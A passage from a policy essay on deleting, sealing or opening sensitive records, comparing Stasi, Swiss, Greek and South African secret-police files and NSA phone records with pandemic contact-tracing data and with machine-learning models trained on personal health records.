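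Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, predicted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that tracking the files at the 700 institutions would be an enormous task. UK Biobank has some leverage. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers that only those who had met their obligations, including deleting data after finishing projects, would regain access to the platform. Institutions that want more data therefore have a reason to reply, but those that have finished have very little.

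This effort does not cover trained models. The committee saw a reasonable prospect that users could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them. But none of its nine recommendations is to ask institutions which models they have trained, and the guide to the deletion form does not mention models. An institution could delete every download, sign the form in good faith and still keep a model's weights. UK Biobank could start a list of these models from its own files, since it reviews researchers' publications and compares them with the approved projects.

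### A model inventory entry

An entry for WardCast might look like this. Whoever compiles the entry should write "unknown" and give the reason where the search failed, because a later reader will take a blank to mean "none".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | WardCast 1.2; forecasts which patients will need a hospital bed within 14 days |
| Holder | University research group; data manager named on file |
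| Legal basis | Epidemic regulations; power ended 31 March 2024, deletion due 30 September 2024 |
| Source records | Agency's test results and contact lists, release 7; 2.1 million people, pseudonymised |
| Training and test sets | 1.9 million people for training and 0.2 million for testing, in separate folders on the university server |
| Backups | Nightly copies of the university server; each expires after 90 days |
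| Training runs | Six, including four trials; logs survive for five |
| Checkpoints | 50 in the surviving logs; 47 found |
| Final weights | 60 million weights, 240 megabytes; copies at the university and two hospitals, with matching hashes |
| Fine-tuned models | One, for children's wards, at the second hospital |
| Distilled models | Unknown; the hospitals' website kept no query log |
| Synthetic data | 100,000 records generated by WardCast; sent to a software supplier for testing |
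| Exported outputs | 14 checked tables and one published paper |
| Decisions influenced | Bed allocation at two hospitals, October 2023 to May 2024 |
| Still to trace | Log and checkpoints of trial run 4; three other checkpoints; the supplier's copies of the synthetic data |

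## Opening, sealing or destroying the records: earlier cases

Once an authority knows what records it holds, it has to decide whether to open them to the people they describe, seal them so that only courts or later historians can use them, or destroy them. Several states faced this choice over secret-police and intelligence files in the late twentieth century, usually after a dictatorship fell or a scandal broke.

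### Opened files: East Germany and Switzerland

The Stasi kept files on about 5.6 million people, according to the encyclopedia article *Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records*. As the regime collapsed in late 1989, officers began to destroy the files. When their industrial shredders soon broke down, they tore up documents by hand. Citizens' committees stopped them by occupying Stasi offices, including the East Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. According to the Oman Observer's *Stasi archive move sparks controversy in Germany*, the surviving material came to 111 kilometres of paper files, more than 1.7 million photographs, thousands of recordings and more than 15,000 bags of paper shreds.

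*Tasks and Structure*, a page by Germany's Federal Archives (Bundesarchiv), explains that the Stasi had archived nearly 51 kilometres of its files itself. Archivists can find a person in that part through the Stasi's own indexes. Another 61 kilometres came from Stasi officers' offices, much of it in disorder, and archivists have had to sort and catalogue it. In the early 1990s, staff also began to piece together the torn documents.

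The parliament of reunified Germany passed the Stasi Records Act on 14 November 1991. The Act gave a new Federal Commissioner custody of all the Stasi files. Public bodies, private organisations and individuals who held Stasi papers had to report them and, with some exceptions for private property, hand them over. In the English translation, *Stasi Files Act* (1991), which includes amendments up to 1998, what people may see depends on their role in the files.

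| Who asks | What they may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A person the Stasi spied on | The file about them, with copies, and the real names of officers and informers | Staff black out other victims' details in copies; no names of informers who were under 18 at the time |
| A third party who merely appears in a file | The same | They must help staff to find the entry, and the search must be worth the effort |
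| A former officer or informer | Their own personnel file | They need a legitimate reason to see their reports on other people |
| An employer or public body | Whether a person worked for the Stasi | Only for listed posts, and for 15 years |
| Prosecutors | Records needed to prosecute crimes of the regime, and some serious crimes such as murder | Only as far as the case requires |
| Intelligence services | No personal data about victims or third parties | Exceptions for protecting their own staff and for catching spies |

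The Commissioner's staff assign these roles separately for each piece of information. Someone who reported on a colleague and was also under Stasi surveillance is an informer in one document and a victim in another. Victims do not have to give a reason for asking to see their files. Informers, and neighbours or colleagues who denounced someone in writing, cannot stop the archive from naming them by arguing that they want to stay anonymous.

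The employer's row in the table covers vetting, which meant checking officials for a Stasi past. Governments could ask about ministers, members of parliament, civil servants, notaries and others in positions of trust. The archive reports what it finds, and the body that asked decides what to do. A file did not count against someone if it showed an agreement to inform but no information supplied. After 15 years, employers could no longer hold work for the Stasi against anyone.

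The Stasi Records Archive reports that it had received 7.35 million requests and petitions by the end of 2021, including 3.34 million from citizens who wanted to see or obtain records. The work is expensive and employs about 1,300 people at 15 locations. Applicants still wait a long time because staff must first screen every file for other people's details. DW's *Stasi records agency disbanded but files live on* (2021) reported that the Commissioner's agency closed on 17 June 2021 and the Federal Archives took over. The files stayed in Berlin and the eastern states, and the 1991 Act still governs access.

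Switzerland also opened its files, although its government had first prepared to destroy them. In November 1989 a parliamentary inquiry reported that the Federal Police kept about 900,000 index cards. According to Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, about a quarter of the cards concerned Swiss citizens, another quarter foreigners living in Switzerland, about a tenth organisations, and the rest foreigners abroad. The inquiry confirmed that the police had systematically recorded lawful opposition politics. An ordinance of March 1990 provided for the destruction of records that officials no longer needed. The government had cleared the cards for destruction but gave them to the Federal Archives after widespread protest, according to Natale, Kurmann and colleagues in *Datenschutz und Geschichtswissenschaften*.

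The authorities received about 320,000 enquiries from people who wanted to know whether the police had a card on them, according to Buschi's *Fichiert und archiviert*. The writer Max Frisch received 13 pages of police records on 1 August 1990 and learned that the police had watched him for more than forty years, according to Gugerli and Mangold.

A special commissioner blacked out the names of case officers, information from foreign services and details of current investigations. The rule on informers was more lenient than the German one. The commissioner concealed the names of people the police had approached and questioned, but disclosed the names of those who had gone to the police evidently to harm the person on the card.

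### Burned files: Greece and South Africa

Greek police kept files on citizens' political beliefs from the 1920s until at least the fall of the military dictatorship in 1974. During and after the civil war of 1946–1949, anyone who wanted a public job, a passport or a driving licence needed a certificate of loyalty, which could shut suspected communists out of much of ordinary life. George Falireas, a civil war veteran, told Reuters that his record as a leftist had "haunted me all my life" (Los Angeles Times, *Greece Burns Secret Files Kept 40 Years on Politics of Private Citizens*).

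Nobody ever catalogued the Greek police files. *Renegotiations of Twentieth-Century History*, an article on access to Greek archives, gives an estimated total of 17 million, while other accounts give 15 or 16 million. The country had just over ten million people, but the police had kept files on the dead and had often opened several on the same person in different places.

In August 1989 a coalition of conservatives and the radical left in Greece decided to burn the files on citizens to mark forty years since the end of the civil war. The socialist party PASOK loudly opposed the plan when parliament debated it. A Public Order Ministry official said the burning was necessary for national reconciliation, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Greece burns files on citizens*. Police trucks took the files to a steelworks outside Athens on 29 August. Historians protested that burning them broke the law on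 public archives, and proposed closing the files for as long as necessary instead.

The Greek government did keep about 2,000 files on well-known politicians and activists because it considered them of special historical interest, but it never explained how it chose them. The Interior Ministry was supposed to open these files after twenty years, but the government then closed them for another twenty. Their catalogue is also secret. Most Greeks lost any chance of learning what the state had known about them. In October 1981, according to the online magazine Eurozine, the historian Leonidas Kallivretakis became the first person to apply formally for his own file. Officials showed him only part of it, briefly, in the minister's office with police present.

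The Greek government burned its files in public, but South Africa's security services destroyed theirs in secret to keep them from the government that would follow apartheid. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *The Destruction of Records* gives the fullest account. The commission investigated the human rights abuses of the apartheid years, and its founding law required it to find out which records officials had destroyed to conceal abuses.

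The Archives Act of 1962 made it a crime to destroy state records without proper authority, which normally meant the permission of the Director of Archives. The Act did not cover documents that "from their nature" called for other treatment, and the security services exploited this phrase. From 1978, guidelines signed by the prime minister let heads of departments destroy classified papers. The state archives service learned of the guidelines only in 1991. That December, government lawyers advised that "sensitive" records were not archives at all.

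In March 1992 the Security Branch of the police was told, apparently by word of mouth, to destroy all its operational records, including paper, microfilm and a computer database, along with any document showing that the records had existed. In 1993 the headquarters of the National Intelligence Service destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm within six to eight months, partly in a steelworks furnace. That June the cabinet approved guidelines for destroying "state sensitive" records throughout the government.

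Brian Currin, the director of Lawyers for Human Rights, took the government to court. In September 1993 both sides agreed that officials would no longer exempt records from the Archives Act just because they were classified. Within weeks a new legal opinion revived the exemption for "state sensitive" records. In November 1994, after the first democratic election, the NIS again sent out guidelines that let offices destroy classified papers on their own authority. Currin later said the only way to enforce the agreement would have been to tie officials' hands and confiscate their equipment. The new cabinet banned all destruction of state records in November 1995, but the successor to the NIS went on destroying inherited files for another year.

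The commission found no body of records from the Civil Co-operation Bureau, a covert military unit. No records survived from an intelligence service the NIS had funded in KwaZulu, so investigators relied on what its former operatives remembered. Some of the files they did locate contained a single document or were empty. The police had also apparently destroyed everything they had confiscated from anti-apartheid organisations, which the commission thought may have been the country's richest record of the struggle. The commission concluded that the destruction of state documents had probably hindered its investigations more than any other factor.

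Some original records survived, including cabinet minutes, hundreds of boxes of Military Intelligence files, the prison service's files on political prisoners and several thousand files at police headquarters, mostly from after 1990. Some backups, lists and derived data also survived. Investigators found eleven backup tapes of the police database, seven of them readable. Three police offices had disobeyed the instruction and kept lists of the files they sent to be destroyed. A small Justice Department directorate, which had recommended whom the government should ban or restrict, ignored the cabinet's guidelines and kept its case files on individuals, dating from 1949 to 1991. These files drew on information from the police, the NIS and military intelligence.

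### Records kept for a lawsuit

The NSA's bulk phone records were in effect sealed when collection ended in November 2015, although nobody had planned it. Under the *Minimization Procedures Applicable to the Retention of Bulk Metadata*, technical staff could open them only to preserve them as evidence or, until 29 February 2016, to check the accuracy of records from the narrower system that replaced the programme.

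FISC asked whether the government could keep the plaintiffs' records and destroy everyone else's. The U.S. government's *Report Describing the Government's Assessment* (2016) concluded that it could not. One lawsuit proposed to represent everyone who had been a residential customer of the phone company AT&T since September 2001, millions of people in all. Another came from 22 organisations, some of which claimed as many as 600,000 members.

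To separate the plaintiffs' records, the NSA would have had to restore its backups to a live database, search for the plaintiffs' numbers, copy the matches and delete the rest. The plaintiffs would first have had to give the NSA every phone number they had used, with dates. The search would have revealed more to the agency than leaving the records untouched, because it would have brought up the number at the other end of each call and, if a number or date was wrong, a stranger's calls.

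In December 2015 Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group behind two of the cases, wrote to the government that her clients had never insisted that the records themselves be kept. They needed evidence because the government would not admit that it had collected their data, and had argued for dismissing the cases because they could not prove it. The government replied that American courts must decide for themselves whether a plaintiff has been harmed, whatever the two sides agree, and that the names of the phone companies involved were secret.

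The main lawsuit ended in June 2022, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it. Lower courts had dismissed it on the ground that the companies' participation was a state secret, as EFF explains, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been lawful. By then, the phone records had been under a court's protection for more than eight years. The minimisation procedures require the NSA to destroy the records promptly once they are no longer needed for litigation, but the agency may keep intelligence reports it had already distributed and the search results on which those reports rested.

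### The case for each choice

The Stasi Records Act's first stated purpose is to let people find out how the Stasi influenced their lives. A file can explain a lost job or a prison sentence and support a claim for compensation. In Greece, anyone who had been refused a public post because of a police report could no longer prove it after August 1989. Reading a file can also hurt, because the informer may turn out to be a friend or relative. Some victims would rather have the papers destroyed. Natale and colleagues mention that some people whom Swiss authorities had subjected to compulsory welfare measures saw the documents themselves as part of the injustice.

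The German Act, as it stood in 1998, was meant to accommodate both wishes. From 1999 a person could ask the archive to remove their own details from the files, or to destroy the pages if the details could not be removed. The archive had to refuse if someone else clearly needed the information as evidence, if historians needed it, or if an official request to see it was still pending. If a page named other victims, the archive could destroy it only with their consent.

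People often argue for burning police files because the details of private lives and political pasts in them could be used for blackmail. But burning the files in government offices does not remove papers that former officers keep at home. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that some South African operatives had taken documents as "insurance policies". In 1997 intelligence officials found several trunks of classified papers that Brigadier Wouter Basson, the former head of the military's chemical and biological warfare programme, had left with a former colleague.

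South Africa's 1993 destruction guidelines warned of the same danger, because copies were already in private hands and the state would need the originals to expose a forgery. The guidelines also predicted that people would draw worse conclusions from gaps in the records than from the documents. These are good reasons for an archive to keep originals, but originals help only against forgeries and misleading extracts. Someone who threatens to publish a true secret can do so whether or not the original survives.

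Surveillance files also contain mistakes, gossip and malicious inventions. In Germany, a person who disputes an entry can have the dispute noted in the file. If the archive has sent incorrect information to an employer, it normally has to send the employer a correction. Burning the files stops anyone from acting on a false entry in future, but people already harmed by one can no longer show that it was false.

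Historians need surveillance files partly to correct what people believe about surveillance. During the Swiss scandal, the public believed that citizens had commonly informed on one another. Buschi, who worked with the archived cards, found that unsolicited reports from private informers were fairly rare. Nobody can make a similar check in Greece. The 2,000 surviving files would be a poor sample even if researchers could read them, because they concern famous people and the police mostly watched ordinary ones.

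Those who wanted to burn the Greek files feared that a future government would use them again. The fear was reasonable, because police had kept adding to the files under both dictatorships and elected governments. Burning is the only choice that does not depend on trusting whoever has the files, but it works only if there are no copies. More than twenty years after the burning, many Greeks still believed that copies existed, and without a catalogue nobody could establish whether they did.

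Whether records are properly sealed depends on who holds them. In the strict sense, a sealed copy is one withdrawn from ordinary use and kept by an independent body for courts, inquiries or later historians. The 2,000 Greek files do not meet this definition because a ministry holds them and can extend the closure as it likes. The American phone records did not meet it either, because they stayed with the agency that the plaintiffs were suing. Germany came closest when it required its intelligence services to hand over all their Stasi records about victims without keeping copies.

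It is doubtful that any of these choices discourages new surveillance. Eurozine argues that burning the files let Greece avoid confronting the habits of its security services, and cites the 2022 scandal over the intelligence service tapping the phones of a journalist and an opposition leader. But Switzerland, which opened its files, had a similar scandal. In 2010 a parliamentary oversight committee found that the Swiss intelligence service had again collected data without the required checks, on more than half of the 200,000 people in a database. The committee described the data as full of irrelevant, false or unnecessary information (swissinfo, 2010).

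### Where models differ from files

These cases concern documents that people can look up and read. An archivist in Berlin can find a person's file from a name and perhaps a former address, but a model has no separate entry for each person. If a patient's records helped to train Foresight, they changed its weights only together with everyone else's, and no group of weights corresponds to her alone. She could enter her medical history and ask for a prediction, but the answer would describe what tends to happen to people with similar histories. It would be much the same if her records had never been in the training data. She could learn something about what the NHS had used only if the model had memorised details of her record.

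The safeguards that make opening records tolerable do not work for trained models either. Staff can black out a neighbour's name before handing a page to the person it describes, but they cannot remove the neighbour's contribution to a model's weights. Nor can they attach a note to a disputed entry inside the model. If a doctor records an epilepsy diagnosis by mistake and a model trains on that record, correcting the record afterwards does not change what the model learned from it.

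A file also mostly affects the person it describes, whereas a model is useful because it makes predictions about other people. The German Act gives rights to people the Stasi spied on and to third parties who appear in the files. It has no category for someone who appears in no file but whom officials judged using other people's files. If a hospital uses WardCast to allocate beds, most of the patients affected may never have been in the epidemic data. A law that opened a model only to the people whose records trained it would exclude those patients.

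The same difference shows why burning the records is not enough. When Greece burned its files, police officers could no longer look up a job applicant's politics. Reconciliation would also have required destroying any model the police had trained on all 17 million files, which recorded people's beliefs together with their families, workplaces and friends. With such a model, the police could still have estimated a new applicant's politics from their village, occupation and relatives, even if the applicant was born after the last file closed.

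The closest parallel in paper records comes from South Africa, where the Justice Department's case files preserved conclusions from police reports after the reports themselves were gone. Historians reading these files can often see which claims came from the police and judge them accordingly, but a model's weights do not show which records produced a given prediction.

A model's small size also makes its destruction harder to verify. Greece needed police trucks and a steel mill to destroy its files, and the press could photograph them going into the fire. A copy of Foresight takes up less than a gigabyte. Someone can delete it in a second, but can copy it almost as quickly, and a photograph of the deletion would not show whether other copies existed. Some Greeks suspected that the police had hidden some of the files, which would have taken a considerable operation, whereas one employee could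 hide a model on a memory stick.

### What an archived model would show an inquiry

The Stasi Records Act defines records to include "evaluation aids", among them programs for automated data processing, though it was not written with trained models in mind. On a natural reading, an archive under such a law would take custody of a model together with the files. Individuals would have no right to inspect the model, because the Act excludes evaluation aids from personal access. If staff cannot find a person's file, that person can at most obtain copies of index cards with their details. Parliamentary committees of inquiry, however, can gather evidence from the records generally, so a committee could probably demand the model.

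Paper records contain only what an officer wrote down, but such a committee could test a model on new cases. Suppose that patients from a poor district complain that WardCast put them at a disadvantage. The committee could invent 10,000 patients and run each of them through the model twice, changing only the district code. If the hospital reserved beds for patients whose predicted risk was above 25 per cent, and 3,000 passed that mark with a richer district's code but only 2,200 with the poorer one's, 800 fewer patients would have been given a reserved bed because of their district alone. Because the patients are invented, the committee could run this test even after the agency had destroyed all the records.

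The test would not explain the difference. People in the poor district may have needed beds less often, or they may have lived further from a hospital and gone less often when they were ill. In that case, the model would have learned from their absence that they needed less care. To tell these explanations apart, the inquiry would need the training records, or at least tables of illness and admissions by district made from the records before they were destroyed.

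An archive would also have to keep more than the weights. Without the list of tokens that stand for medical events, nobody could enter a patient's history into Foresight or understand the output. The inquiry would need the software that runs the model and the exact version in use on the relevant dates, which the hash in an inventory can confirm. South African investigators had a simpler version of this problem with their police tapes, and could not confirm that four of them were readable.

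The Truth and Reconciliation Commission often wanted to know who had ordered an operation, who had paid for it and which ministers had known. Investigators needed minutes, budgets, personnel files and written instructions to find out, and no model could have replaced them. A model's weights do not show who approved its training or on what legal basis. They are also weaker evidence of whose data an agency used. The American plaintiffs had to show that the NSA had collected their calls, and a model trained on those calls would have been much weaker proof than the records. A signed list of the sources and people in the training set would be better evidence than the model, and it would remove one reason for keeping the records. But the list would itself be personal data, so it would need an independent custodian.

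A model also does not record what people did with its predictions. Doctors may have ignored WardCast's scores, or followed them only when the wards were full. If an archive kept the model but the hospitals destroyed their bed records, an inquiry could show that patients from the poor district received lower scores, but not that any of them had been refused a bed.

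## What happened to pandemic tracing data

Governments that introduced contact-tracing systems in 2020 promised, at the start or soon afterwards, to delete the data, because they needed people to join. Several of these systems have since closed, but the NHS still holds England's pandemic GP dataset. When a system closed, the amount of data the government had to delete depended largely on where the system had stored it.

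### Contacts kept on the phone

Singapore's TraceTogether and Australia's COVIDSafe both used Bluetooth to detect when two users were close together. Users registered by sending the government a phone number and a few other details. Whenever two users met, their phones exchanged encrypted codes, and each phone stored the other's code with the date, the length of the meeting and a measure of distance. Phones deleted these records after 21 days in Australia and 25 in Singapore. Officials asked users to upload their records only if they tested positive. The server then matched the codes to registered users, and contact tracers got in touch with them.

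Very few Australians uploaded contact records from the COVIDSafe app. The Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) gives more than 7.9 million registrations and 792 uploads, which contained 1.65 million "handshakes", each a single exchange between two phones. All other contact records stayed on users' phones until they expired. When the government came to delete the data, its central store held registration details for millions of people but contact records from only those 792 uploads.

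The registration details were still worth protecting, because they linked codes to people. In *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021), Vivian Balakrishnan, the Singaporean minister in charge of the programme, explained that when a user left, the server deleted their registration within three to five working days. After that, nobody could decrypt the codes that other people's phones had stored from that user. But if the user had already uploaded data for contact tracing, the government kept that data until the programme ended.

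Norway's second app, which replaced a withdrawn first version in December 2020, gave its operator, the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, even less data. According to the app's privacy statement (*Personvernerklæring*), the institute can extract only the number of people who use the app and the number who choose to report an infection. It uses these figures to evaluate the app.

Other systems collected much more data centrally. Singapore also ran SafeEntry, a national check-in system that replaced paper visitor logs at workplaces, shops and public buildings. Norway's first app sent its users' positions to a central server. Such records show where large numbers of people went, so they are much more useful for training a model than 792 lists of Bluetooth codes.

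### Singapore's assurance and the police

Under TraceTogether's privacy statement, data shared with the health ministry could be used only to trace people who might have been exposed to Covid-19. In January 2021, Desmond Tan, a minister of state, told parliament that the police could obtain any data, including TraceTogether's, for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data Will Be Used*, 2021). The opposition MP Gerald Giam then asked whether the government had broken its privacy assurance, according to the news site Mothership (2021). The police had already used the app's data in a murder investigation, as Tarabay (2021) reported in *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data*.

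The next day Balakrishnan told parliament, in his *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021), that he "had not thought of" the Code when he gave his earlier assurances. He argued that the police could also obtain phone and bank records, and that it would be unreasonable to put any class of data out of reach in a murder or terrorism case. The app's design limited what the police could get. Contacts were stored on people's own devices, so the police had to order someone involved in an investigation to hand over a phone or token (the small device Singapore gave to people who did not want to use the app). Balakrishnan also promised to stand the programme down "happily and cheerfully" once the pandemic was over.

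On 8 January 2021, Singapore's government acknowledged "our error" in not having mentioned the Criminal Procedure Code, and promised a law (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). It introduced an urgent bill in Parliament on 1 February. The *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (Parliament of Singapore, 2021) limited public agencies to using personal tracing data for contact tracing, except that police could use it to investigate seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. Ministers could not add to the list by order. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told Parliament that only officers of inspector rank or above could request the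 data.

The new law restricted the police more than the Criminal Procedure Code had in January, but it also gave them access that people had not agreed to when they joined and accepted the privacy statement. People's view of the episode mostly depended on whether they compared the law with the code or with the privacy statement. Harish Pillay, a software engineer who had volunteered to help with the app, told Tarabay that he felt disappointed and trusted it less. Phil Robertson of Human Rights Watch feared that other governments would copy Singapore. Jonathan Kok, a lawyer, was surprised that the police wanted the data, since it showed only who had been near whom in the last few weeks.

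Few people left the programme after the admission. In January 2021 about 78 per cent of residents were taking part. By the end of April, according to Balakrishnan, the programme had 4.9 million members, about 92 per cent of people over the age of six, and only 1,155 had asked to leave. But membership is a weak measure of trust. Kok told Tarabay that many people were talking about switching their devices on only when they needed to go out.

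### Deletion in Singapore

Singapore ended its tracing programme in stages. In February 2023 the health ministry announced it had deleted the identifiable tracing data from its servers. The government kept people's registration details so it could restart the systems quickly if a dangerous new variant appeared. It then decided it would no longer need the systems after 5 January 2024, which meant the 2021 law required it to delete the data.

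*Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, reported that, as of 1 February 2024, the government had deleted all personal data and registration details from both systems and dismantled the servers. The one exception was the TraceTogether data from a murder in May 2020. The police will keep that data indefinitely because, the ministry said, someone may challenge the conviction or sentence many years later, and the police may then have to disclose it.

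This exception is narrow and the reason for it is sound, but the police did not need special permission to keep the file. The 2021 law required the system's administrator to delete the data in the system, and public agencies to delete any other records they had used for contact tracing. Neither requirement covers a police file used in a murder investigation. If the police had obtained data in 50 cases, the law would have let them keep all 50 files. The public knows of only one case because the government chose to announce it.

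The law also overrode a section of the National Library Board Act, which covers the national archives, so nobody could keep the records as history. Chng (2024), in *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency*, reports that five million residents and some ten million visitors had used the two systems. Chng, a technology journalist, praised the government for deleting the data but asked how she could know that it was gone. An executive at a storage company told her that organisations now usually erase data by overwriting it several times, where they once shredded the disks, but he did not know how the government had stored or wiped the data. Chng called for an audit with published findings. The ministry's announcement did not mention any independent check.

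### Australia's COVIDSafe

Australia launched its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, on 26 April 2020 and passed a law for it within three weeks. The *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* made it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to collect, use or disclose app data except for contact tracing and a few connected tasks, such as keeping the system secure. It was also a crime for anyone, including employers and shops, to require people to use the app. The Act overrode any existing law that would have permitted a banned use, so Australian police could not rely on their general powers to get the data, as Singapore's police had. Only a later Act that expressly overrode this one could have given them access.

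The Act also required the health minister to set an end date once satisfied that the app was no longer necessary or no longer likely to be effective. The department then had to stop collecting data, delete everything in the central store as soon as reasonably practicable, and inform users and the privacy regulator. The special rules were automatically repealed 90 days after the end date.

The minister, Mark Butler, set the date at 16 August 2022. The department deleted the store and all its backups 45 days later, on 30 September. The regulator published its check, OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* (2022), on 30 November. Its staff reviewed documents from the department and interviewed key employees, with help from the accounting firm PwC. They concluded that the department had stopped collecting data and deleted it in time. This was an outside check, but the regulator relied on evidence from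 the department and did not search the department's systems for leftover copies.

OAIC found the department only partially compliant on one point, though it considered the risk low. The department had told people to delete the app and that it had deleted their data, but it told them that it could no longer collect data only in the last version of the app. Its final report to parliament slightly overstated OAIC's findings by saying that the department had met all its privacy obligations. The department needed registration data to send text messages and app notifications, so it could not contact users directly after the deletion. It had sent notifications to about 3.3 million of them beforehand, and it announced the deletion on two government websites.

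Copies outside the central store were a bigger gap. State and territory health officials did the contact tracing, and OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* lists among the regulator's concerns that three of their authorities had collected app data into their own paper or electronic records. The duty to delete data at the end of the programme, and the regulator's check on that deletion, covered only the central store. Any copies in state files probably concerned few people, because the uploads had produced just 2,829 potential close contacts. But when the special rules expired in November 2022, those copies lost the protection of the criminal penalties, and only ordinary privacy law applied to them.

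Deleting data had also been a problem during the programme. Users could ask the department to delete their registration at any time, but OAIC's *COVIDSafe Report November 2021–May 2022* described how requests could fail when users mistyped their number or did not answer a confirmation message. The department also had no measures to stop staff using data that was waiting for deletion.

### Norway's first app

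Norway's public health institute launched its first app, Smittestopp, in April 2020. The government had authorised it with the Norwegian Ministry of Health and Care Services' *Forskrift om digital smittesporing og epidemikontroll i anledning utbrudd av Covid-19* (2020), a regulation on digital contact tracing and epidemic control. The app was meant to warn contacts and also to analyse aggregated data on the population, a second function that Norway's national human rights institution, NIM (2020), noted when it raised legal concerns that April.

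The second function helps explain why the app collected so much data. Amnesty International's *Norway* (2020) found that the app tracked users live or nearly live by frequently uploading their GPS coordinates to a central server. It ranked the app among the most alarming of those it had examined in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. The institute had promised in *Digital smittesporing med Smittestopp* to delete all personal data after 30 days.

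In June 2020 the Norwegian Data Protection Authority announced that it intended to temporarily ban the Norwegian Institute of Public Health from processing data from its Covid-19 contact tracing app. It considered the intrusion on privacy out of proportion to the low level of infection, given the technology the institute had chosen and the limited public support for the app. EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020) records that the institute had until 23 June to reply. On 15 June the institute announced that it would suspend the app and delete all the data it had collected.

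The institute's director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed with the regulator, saying in the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020) that deletion would weaken the country's preparedness. Almost 600,000 people were then sharing data. According to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*, a study of the affair, the regulator issued its temporary ban in July and the institute gave up the app. Norway therefore deleted the data because a regulator intervened during the pandemic, and the government never had to decide that the emergency was over.

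When the institute announced the deletion, it reported from its first analyses that people had begun keeping less distance from each other, with a noticeable change around 10 May. Officials could still use this finding after the deletion, but nobody could check it against the location records.

### Israel and South Korea

Some authorities did not rely on voluntary apps to trace contacts. In South Korea, government workers could review hundreds of hours of surveillance camera footage and go through patients' phone and credit card records, according to Tarabay. In Israel, the Shin Bet, the internal security service, used its own phone-tracking technology to find people who had been near a patient. In April 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that this tracking could continue only under a specific law. Tarabay described the ruling as a ban, but it was narrower, and parliament passed such a law that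 July.

Retiring this kind of data is harder to define. Phone companies keep call records for billing and banks keep card payments for their own accounts, and these originals remain when a health ministry deletes its extracts. A security service may hold the same phone data for counterterrorism under a permanent law. When tracing ended, health authorities in both countries would have lost access to people's movements, but the records that revealed those movements would have remained. It is not clear how much of their extracts the two governments deleted.

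### Wuxi and the rest of China

When China abruptly ended its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, local officials had to decide what to do with the data from three years of mass testing and health codes, the phone apps whose colours determined where people could go. In March 2023 Wuxi, an eastern city of 7.5 million people, held a public ceremony to destroy a billion pieces of personal data, about 130 for each resident. Gan's *Chinese city claims to have destroyed 1 billion pieces of personal data* reports that the data came from tests, contact tracing and measures against imported cases. The city also shut 40 apps, according to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*.

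*Wuxi deletes COVID-related personal data* (Cang, 2023) reports that Yan Chunshui, deputy director of the city's data administration, said destroying the data was one of the most effective ways to prevent breaches and also saved storage space. The city invited outside auditors and notaries to make sure nobody could restore the data, according to Asia News Network's *Wuxi city destroys Covid-related data to protect privacy* (2023). On paper, that was a stronger check than Singapore's. But as with the Greek police files, destroying records in public did not rule out copies elsewhere. Wuxi also described the destroyed records as only the first batch.

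China's Guangdong province announced that it had deleted the data from its health code app, but some regions planned to keep theirs for digital government projects, according to Cai's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*, in the South China Morning Post. A person close to the data system of one provincial capital told the newspaper that the city's pandemic data was "high quality" and would probably go into a police database. Shanghai decided to turn its health code into a permanent city code, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023). Data that cities kept may still be available to train models.

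### What the rules covered

The table's last column, on derived data and models, is complete only for Singapore and Australia, whose laws set out the deletion duty in detail.

| System | Promise | End date | What the authorities deleted | Exceptions | Who checked | Derived data or models in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: TraceTogether and SafeEntry | Contact tracing only, with serious crimes added in 2021; delete once no longer needed | 5 January 2024 | All personal tracing data and registration details, by 1 February 2024 | One murder case, which the police keep indefinitely | No independent check announced | Anonymised data exempt; no mention of models |
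| Australia: COVIDSafe | Contact tracing only; delete once the minister sets an end date | 16 August 2022 | Central store and backups, on 30 September 2022 | Aggregated data sets, kept under the archives law | OAIC, from the department's documents and interviews | Statistics on registrations exempt; no mention of models |
| Norway: first Smittestopp app | Delete after 30 days | 16 June 2020 | All personal data in the central database, by the institute's account | Published findings | Unknown | Analysis of aggregated data was a stated function; models unknown |
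| Israel: Shin Bet phone tracking | Time-limited emergency law | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea: camera, phone and card records | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| China: Wuxi | Unknown | Policy ended December 2022 | First batch of one billion items, in March 2023 | Later batches unknown | Auditors and notaries invited by the city | Unknown |

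Neither the Australian Act nor the Singaporean bill mentions trained models, although legislators wrote both specifically to control what the government could do with the data. Neither government appears to have trained a model on the data, so the omission did no known harm. But such a model would have had an odd legal status under both laws.

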